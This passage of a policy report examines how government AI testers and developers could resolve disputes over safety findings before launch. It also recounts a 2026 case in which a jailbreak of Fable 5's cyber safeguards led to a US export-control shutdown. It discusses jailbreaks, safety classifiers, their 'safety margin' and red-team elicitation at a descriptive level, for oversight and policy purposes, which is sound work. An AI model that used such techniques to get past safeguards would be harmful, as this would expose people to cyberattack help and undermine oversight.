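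If the 1 May release were only to trusted partners and the public release came a month later, the developer could fix the agent jailbreak while only the partners had the model, and might not need an extension. A capability finding on 26 April would be different, because hospitals or power companies might need months to fix the software that the model could attack. Fourteen days would help them only a little, so the developer would have to consider restricting access for much longer.

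The extension also requires both sides to agree that the late finding is severe. A developer with a launch event booked for 1 May has a strong incentive to rate the agent jailbreak one level lower.

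## How can a disagreement over a finding be settled before launch?

Suppose the tester rates the agent jailbreak of 26 April as high and the developer rates it as medium. If only a high rating can delay the release, they have four days to resolve the difference. Another test run would help if they disagree about whether the jailbreak works, but not if they disagree about how much harm is tolerable.

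No testing agreement between a government and an AI developer has a published dispute procedure. Unless an unpublished text contains one, the two sides would have to improvise.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Question in dispute | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result real? | The developer repeats the attack and the model fails | Another run with the same version, tools and prompts |
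| Does it cross a threshold? | Both sides accept that the model broke into 9 of 20 networks, but differ on whether this is "expert-level" | A threshold that the two sides wrote in numbers before the test |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Both accept that the jailbreak took 40 hours to develop, but differ on whether that would stop real attackers | Evidence about attackers, then a judgement about how much delay is enough |
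| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Both accept that the model will help some criminals and also help hospitals find flaws in their own systems | A decision by someone answerable for it |

Whether a result is real and whether it crosses a threshold are mainly technical questions, but the second is technical only if someone has defined the threshold precisely. Governments can define thresholds precisely without revealing their assessment methods. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that US export rules published limits such as bit lengths for encryption, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

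Even a precise threshold can be too high for a test to measure. The AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks would take a human expert at most 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones. If an agreement set its threshold at 40 hours of expert work, the institute couldn't tell from those tasks whether either model had crossed it.

More testing can help settle a dispute about safeguards by measuring, for example, how long a jailbreak takes to develop. Whether a given time, such as 40 hours, is long enough also depends on who the attackers are and how patient they will be. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, and technical staff have no special authority on that.

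A developer that considers the risk acceptable may find it easier to criticize the test than to say so. A tester that considers the risk unacceptable can keep asking for more tests. An agreement could therefore require each side to state in writing which of the four questions it disputes and what it accepts. If the developer accepts that the model broke into 9 networks, nobody has to spend days repeating the test.

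### Four successes against nine

Suppose the developer and the tester each give the model 20 network-attack tasks. The model succeeds on 4 (20%) in the developer's test and 9 (45%) in the tester's.

Chance could produce that gap. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often the 13 successes would split at least this unevenly if they fell at random across the 40 tasks. The developer would have 4 or fewer about 8.8% of the time, and so would the tester. The total is about 18%, well above the 5% threshold below which researchers conventionally rule out chance.

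If both sides used the same 20 tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task. Suppose the model solved 4 tasks in both tests and another 5 only in the tester's. If neither test made success more likely, each of those 5 tasks was equally likely to favor either test, so all 5 would favor the same one only about 6% of the time. If the model instead solved 2 tasks in both tests, 2 only in the developer's and 7 only in the tester's, the totals would still be 4 and 9, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

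Larger tests would also help. If the same percentages held over 60 tasks in each test, with 12 successes against 27, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Rerunning the original 20 tasks would show how much the model's performance varies between runs, but not whether those tasks are typical.

A figure of 18% means that the tests are too small to show whether the two scores agree. The gap could easily be real, because the two teams may have tested under different conditions.

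Perhaps the developer allowed one attempt per task, while the tester allowed three and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. If the model had a 20% chance on every attempt, it would fail all three attempts 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). It would solve the other 49% of the tasks, or about 10 of 20, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gap. The effect would be smaller if the model always solved some tasks and never solved others.

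The teams may also have given the model different tools or instructions. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system for building practice networks that AI agents try to attack. In its tests, Kimi K3's success rate was 15.4% with the least information about the task, 20.1% with somewhat more and 55.7% with the most.

Finally, the developer and the tester may have used different versions of the model. *RangeFactory* counted a refusal as a failure, as many testers do. If the developer tested the release version and the tester used one without safeguards, five refusals could account for the whole gap, even though the model's underlying ability was the same.

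Staff should compare their records before they run new tests. *CT0* (2026) reports tests of AI on cybersecurity tasks. In one set of results, transcripts showed that 117 of 171 subtasks had ended without an answer after five steps. Such failures are weak evidence of what the model could have done with more steps.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI security agents, recommends a way to check the effect of a budget without another test. Researchers take a completed run and work out what would have happened if a lower limit had stopped it early. In the example, staff could count how many of the tester's 9 successes came before the developer's limit, which might take an afternoon. If 4 did, both results are right, and the two sides can discuss which limit is more realistic.

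### Why the higher score usually counts for more

A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. A valid score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If the tester's 9 successes are valid, the developer's lower count of 4 doesn't refute them.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the British institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to see how far scores depend on effort. They measured effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit new answers after a wrong one.

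Scores rose substantially with larger budgets on several benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation more than those of the last.

Larger token budgets make the most difference in tests of long attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, each tenfold increase in computing effort raised performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Shorter tasks depend less on very large budgets. About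 8% of cyber tasks required more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. Differences in elicitation could easily produce the gap of 25 percentage points between 4 and 9 successes.

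However, more effort doesn't always raise the score. On a set of defensive security tasks in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some other models. A developer can reasonably argue that a small budget was enough if it shows that performance had stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on time or steps can make performance falsely appear to level off, so the tester should check whether such a limit caused the plateau.

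This suggests that a tester claiming a dangerous capability should first have to demonstrate a success that others can reproduce. The burden of proof would then shift to the developer, who would have to show that the success was invalid, perhaps because the model found the answers online, or that no realistic attacker could match the test conditions. A lower score from the developer's own testing would not be enough.

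Developers can fairly object to this rule that a tester with unlimited effort can nearly always find something, and that nobody can prove a capability is absent. The two sides could agree beforehand on the strongest attacker they want to guard against, then set the budget, time and tools to match. McFadyen and colleagues note that tests with high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, while tests with low budgets show what people with fewer resources could do.

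They should also agree on what feedback the model gets during a test. In the institute's cyber tests, models received feedback on whether they had completed the task and could try again if they had not. That is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. It's less realistic for instructions on growing a virus, where a mistake might take weeks of laboratory work to discover.

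The threshold determines how much the 18% figure matters. If the threshold is a success rate of 40%, the two sides need more tasks. If it is completing even one expert-level attack, a single verified success is enough to meet it.

### Six procedures and what they cost

The durations in this table are rough estimates for a single finding, and assume that both sides already have staff available.

| Procedure | Most useful for | Days | How it can fail |
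|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply from the developer | Finding out what is in dispute | 2 | Nobody has to answer it |
| Joint retest on an agreed protocol | Whether the result is real | 4 | The two sides argue about the protocol instead |
| Third evaluator | Whether the result is real or crosses a threshold | 5 to 7 with contracts and clearances in place, weeks without | It adds a third score that neither side accepts |
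| Escalation to named officials | Safeguards and acceptable risk | 2 for each level | Senior people give way to commercial or political pressure |
| Dissent in the system card | Whatever remains unsettled | 0 | The developer edits it or the government blocks it |
| Paused clock | Making time for the other procedures | Up to an agreed limit | One side uses the delay as leverage |

The developer should first reply to the finding in writing. To write a useful reply, it needs to know why the tester reached its conclusion, so De Mooy wants developers to receive the evidence, reasoning and standard behind any decision, apart from narrow security redactions. The tester should then have to answer the reply in writing, perhaps within a day.

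For a joint retest, the two sides might spend one day agreeing on the protocol, two days running the tests and one day reading the transcripts. The *CT0* researchers fixed their budget, prompts and scoring thresholds before testing, and recorded digital fingerprints of the input files so that nobody could change them unnoticed. If the developer wants a limit of 1 million tokens and the tester wants 10 million, they should run both, because a result from a limit in between wouldn't correspond to any particular attacker. The two sides also need to keep a copy of the original model version, because retesting the repaired one can't show whether the first result was real.

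A third evaluator could finish within a week if it had a narrow question, such as whether the model completed those 9 tasks without outside help. The agreement should specify in advance whether the answer is binding. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outside auditors would reduce reliance on governments for technical expertise and speed. But an auditor without a security clearance couldn't examine a classified finding, and one that depends on the developer for future work might hesitate to rule against that developer.

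Escalation works best for questions that more data can't answer. Each side could name a senior official who took no part in the test, and the two officials would have two days to decide. The FDA allows 30 days at each level of appeal. If the officials still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, the developer has the final say under a voluntary agreement, unless it has agreed otherwise.

The developer's official also needs to know how much weight to give the tester's result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies in which developers explain how they will keep serious risks at an acceptable level. According to METR, three of these policies say the developer intends to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which might also help with evaluations. That gives executives little guidance on whether to compare the tester's score of 9 or their own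 score of 4 with a threshold. A developer could commit to using the higher valid score or explaining to its board in writing why it did not.

If the disagreement remains after these steps, the developer could publish a short statement from the tester in the system card. The tester might say that it considers the safeguards against long cyberattacks inadequate, without describing the jailbreak. CERT/CC does something similar when it publishes a vendor's objections to its own assessment. The tester would need the right to have its statement published unedited, and an American tester would also need permission from the White House, which has restricted CAISI's publications. A statement does little to protect people from a severe danger, but the prospect of one gives the developer a reason to resolve the disagreement.

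The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an example of a pause without published rules. The limited release that the government had requested began on 26 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. De Mooy objects that nobody had defined when the time limit began, what justified an extension or what happened when the limit expired.

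She proposes a maximum review period, after which the release goes ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. A developer could answer questions slowly until the period ends and the release goes ahead by default, so the clock should stop while the tester waits for information, as it does in the FDA's device reviews.

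For the agent jailbreak, the tester's written rating of "high" could be enough to pause the release during the dispute. The developer would reply by 29 April, the two sides would agree on a protocol on 30 April and finish the retest on 3 May, and the named officials would decide by 5 May. If they settled on "medium", the tester's mistake would have delayed the launch by four days. If they settled on "high", the dispute would have added no delay, because the repair that began on 27 April wouldn't be ready until 7 May anyway. The developer must start the repair before the dispute is over to avoid adding delay, so the agreement should specify that a repair isn't an admission.

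### When the NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gives a developer even less chance to contest a finding, because it provides no appeal once the NSA's director has designated a model as a covered frontier model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA uses "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

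The NSA's benchmark has no outside check, so the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate assessors from among its federally funded research and development centers. These centers are nonprofit organisations that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

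These centers already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services.

The centers would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. They hold contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the federation itself cites their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking. They could probably catch a badly designed test or a scoring error, but they might be slower to conclude that a major sponsor had set the wrong threshold.

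There is a good case for keeping the decision inside cleared agencies. Officials may know from intelligence reports what foreign hackers can already do, or which government systems have flaws that the model could exploit. Both affect how dangerous a model with a given score is, but officials may be unable to share either with an outside assessor. Involving one would also increase the risk of a leak. A public official can answer to Congress for the decision in a way that a contractor can't.

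These arguments support keeping the decision secret more strongly than they support leaving the test unchecked. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but argues that the criteria for restricting a model should be public so that companies can plan around them. It also argues that CAISI should lead evaluation.

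Neither the cleared agencies nor CAISI has much spare capacity. CISA, one of the three agencies that set up the classified benchmarking, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for reliable and systematic assessments. In November, the Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million.

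The federation admits that an outside assessor would add time and cost. The government could reduce the delay by having the assessor check the benchmark before any model arrives. The assessor would then need to examine individual results only when the developer and the NSA disagreed.

### When testers disagree among themselves

A tester's staff may also disagree with each other. One evaluator might consider the agent jailbreak critical, while her manager thinks she tested it under unrealistic conditions. If the manager leaves the jailbreak out of the report, the developer won't hear about it.

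The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for handling disagreements. An employee can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft before the agency settles its position. An employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion after the agency has a position.

NRC (2023) sets out how this second procedure works. Staff normally try to resolve the matter informally before they file. Once they file, a program manager aims to settle it within 10 business days, often by bringing the employee and the decision-maker together. If that fails, a panel of experts independent of the issue reviews the opinion and reports to a senior official, who must issue a written decision with reasons. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors can't appeal.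 If an opinion raises an immediate safety concern, senior officials can act on it without waiting for the panel.

The NRC's rules forbid retaliation. The agency revised them partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and their chilling effect on staff, which suggests that a written ban may not be enough.

The NRC's procedure used to be too slow for an AI launch, with a goal of 135 business days (about six months) for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. In March 2026 the agency cut the goal for a decision to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The goal for non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 business days, is now 11 to 15. The agency ranks each case by its importance to safety and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two trial non-concurrence cases took an average of 7.5 business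 days.

The agency made these changes under pressure from Congress and the president to license reactors faster, and two trials are too few to show whether the quicker reviews are as thorough. The procedures add little to the agency's workload because employees use them about ten times a year at most. Even so, 21 business days would take up almost all of a 30-day test window.

AI testers would need a shorter version. The evaluator could write a page explaining her objection, a colleague from another team could review it, and the head of the testing body could decide in writing within two business days. Contractors should be able to object in the same way, because they may have run the test. Meanwhile, the developer should still receive the 24-hour notice, marked as disputed, so that an internal argument doesn't delay the repair.

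It is less clear whether the developer should see the internal dissent once the tester has made its decision. The dissent might reveal a weakness in the finding. But the developer could quote it in later arguments, and evaluators might then stop writing down their doubts. A reasonable compromise would be to give the developer the technical objection without the evaluator's name.

Two agencies of the same government can also disagree. If CAISI rates a jailbreak moderate and the NSA rates it severe, each should send the developer its own result and methods, because a negotiated joint rating would hide the reasons for the difference. The testing agreement should also specify which agency's rating can pause the release. Otherwise the developer could satisfy one agency and still face action from the other.

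## What happened when the US government acted alone in June 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model whose safeguards the US government had helped test. Three days later, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it. CAISI is part of that department, but the order was based on a finding from Amazon.

### Before the launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

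In the weeks before launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not break down the hours, so the governments' share is unknown. It wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for cyber capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak that the British institute developed within hours that month, unless the institute's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal or concerned a different subject.

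Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch date several times and that officials had not objected. Some officials may have had objections that they didn't pass on. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

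Multiple sources also told Fox Business that the government had described the launch to Anthropic as the first test case for Executive Order 14409 (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Trump had signed the order a week earlier and officials had not yet finished its framework, so the two sides had no agreed criteria to apply.

### How Amazon's finding reached the cabinet

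Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and the company promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

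Amazon also gave officials its written report that night. At least five other companies called senior officials by Friday morning, Axios reported.

It is unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, Amazon was acting much like a government contractor, and a testing agreement could have covered its findings; otherwise, it was a customer raising a concern.

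Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). His answer doesn't establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before the order went out.

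### The notice Anthropic received

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. Anthropic said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

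Protect Democracy wrote in its September court filing that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive. Axios, in a more detailed account, reported that the 90-minute deadline was set on the earlier call, and Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore most likely received an informal demand with a 90-minute deadline on the call, then a letter a little over four hours later containing a legal order with no grace period.

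The two sides also disagree about when the conversation began. An administration official told Axios that officials had spoken with Anthropic for hours "early Friday". If he meant the morning, that conflicts with a first call at 1 p.m. Another official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Phone records would settle this, but neither side is known to have released any.

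Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

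### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, gave the administration's version in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes the post in detail. The table shows his version and remarks from unnamed officials alongside Anthropic's version.

| Question | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
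| How serious was the flaw? | Grave, because it enabled the operation of a cyberweapon | Narrow, because it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known |
| Did other models carry the same risk? | No, because none had reached Mythos's level of capability | Yes, because weaker public models could produce the same results |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | No, officials gave no details and the company never refused to fix anything |
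| Why did the government use export controls? | As a last resort, after hours of requests | Because of a misunderstanding |

The evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model is fairly strong. Fable 5 was still online when the 90 minutes ran out, and Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull it voluntarily. The evidence that he refused to repair it is much weaker. That claim comes from Sacks and unnamed officials, and concerns a few hours when the company was still arguing about whether the flaw mattered. Officials could easily have taken that argument for a refusal.

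Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon had demonstrated. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests in which less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had left this code out of its 12 June statement, making the flaw sound slightly milder than it was.

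Anthropic ran these tests itself. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning that the controls could do more harm than good, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. They mainly worried that defenders would lose the best tools while Chinese models caught up.

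These arguments don't fully address the administration's concern. Anthropic compared what the models had produced, while officials worried about what else Fable 5 might produce once someone bypassed its safeguards. Jailbreaking a weak model gives an attacker a weak model's help at most, but the same kind of jailbreak on Fable 5 might eventually give access to Mythos's full abilities.

Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only the "safety margin". Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. The company had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The main question is therefore whether anyone could have extended Amazon's technique beyond the margin. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed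 no capability unique to Mythos, but the company published no results from attempts to extend the technique.

The government may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The public evidence doesn't show how much either matter influenced the decision.

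### Repair, retest and return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Tom Brown, a company co-founder, took over the negotiations from Amodei, according to a CNBC report cited by The Record. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that a deal was in progress.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests to Fable 5 during ordinary coding and debugging than before.

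Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind the 99% or say how much it had varied the prompts. Even a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who automates the attempts, but the company wrote that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, so it can't show how well Fable 5 would withstand others.

Anthropic added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards as well, its view would be hard to reconcile with the reason for the shutdown. But CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement on the retest, perhaps because of the limits on its public reports, so readers can't check whether it attached conditions to that view or tried to extend the technique.

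On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could choose who received it. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had decided that it could safely return (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

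Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Press accounts of the shutdown's length range from two weeks to roughly three. Counting from about 10 p.m. on 12 June, the approved organisations waited at least 14 days for Mythos 5, and the public waited between 18 and 19 days for Fable 5.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

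Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can use these letters to tell a particular company privately that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that this one had not gone through interagency review and did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications can involve.

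Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzed the letter after Bloomberg published it. The first problem it identifies is a mismatch between the rule and the order. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

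The second problem is whether Anthropic exported anything. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Letting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office copy Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is probably a release, because she could then run the model elsewhere. A Canadian student in Boston who types a question into a chat window receives an answer, but never the weights or the source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

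The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

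Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal basis plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The argument looks reasonably good for controlling the weights but weak for controlling ordinary customers' use.

No court has settled the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. With no ruling against it, BIS could send a similar letter to another developer.

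Four House members, two from each party, had also written to Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, and who decides whether access can be restored and by what criteria. A developer in Anthropic's position would need the same answers to know what to fix.

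### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic published a set of commitments on 30 June. It described them as a mix of existing work with the government and new proposals, so not all of them were concessions.

| Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|
| Give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Before broad release; no number of days |
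| Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the government | "Quickly"; no deadline |
| Share the safeguards it builds in response, for independent testing | None |
| Send the government its threat intelligence reports | Before publication; no minimum period |
| Begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks | Immediately, once their severity is confirmed |
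| Provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research | During test periods for some staff; otherwise none |
| Take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse and work on a shared industry standard | None |

Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it began work on the severity scale described earlier.

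The lack of deadlines could cause another dispute. Suppose Anthropic learns of a jailbreak on a Monday, confirms it on Thursday and notifies the government the following Tuesday. The company could reasonably consider eight days quick for a careful investigation, while an official who expected a call on the first day could reasonably find it slow. Even the promise of immediate action takes effect only after someone has confirmed the severity, which the two sides disagreed about in June.

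Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. This makes a vague promise riskier for a developer, because the official who judges whether the developer has kept it can also shut the model down.

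The published terms place no matching duties on the government. Officials did not promise to report their own findings to Anthropic within a set time, put future objections in writing, or finish testing by a particular date.

### The request to OpenAI

Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", and the company said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

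A limit before launch does less damage than a shutdown afterwards, because customers haven't yet built their work around the model. But OpenAI received a request, not a public order that it could challenge in court. It had good reason to take the request seriously, because the government had taken a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

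### Which terms would have changed the outcome?

A duty on government testers to report findings within 24 hours would have made no difference in Amazon's case, because Amazon made its finding after launch and told Anthropic promptly. An embargo on Amazon might have delayed the government's response, but it would be hard to defend a rule that stops a company from warning officials about what it believes is a national security threat.

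A dispute procedure for outside findings could have helped more. Before acting, the government would send the developer the evidence in writing and have CAISI reproduce the result on the developer's model and on weaker ones. Anthropic objected on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, though it had also seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. A four-day retest starting that Friday would have finished on 16 June, two weeks before the controls ended.

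The retest would have settled whether to withdraw Fable 5 only if the two sides had already agreed what result justified a withdrawal. If the agreed threshold was that the model gave help weaker public models couldn't, and CAISI confirmed Anthropic's comparisons, Fable 5 would have stayed online. If the threshold was any bypass of the cyber safeguards, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model, but it would have known the threshold before launch and could have released the model to fewer people.

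The agreement could also have required a temporary safeguard during the retest. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic might have sent every request related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 for four days and left Fable 5 available for other work. Amazon's technique had already got past the classifiers that sort these requests, so Anthropic would have needed a cruder filter that also blocked many harmless requests. Customers would probably have preferred that to losing the model. A named contact on each side, reachable at any hour, would have prevented the argument about whether Amodei was available.

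If the NSA did want controls before 9 June, the most useful term would have been one requiring every agency involved to state its objections in writing before the planned release. Anthropic could then have argued its case or delayed the launch without cutting off anyone who already depended on the model.

These terms would not have helped much if officials acted mainly on distrust of the company or suspicion of Chinese access. Anthropic also could not have protected itself by keeping government testers away, since the finding came from a business partner. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. His fear is reasonable, but no public evidence shows that officials used a result from the government's own tests against Anthropic.

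## When should a government be free to act alone, and within what limits?

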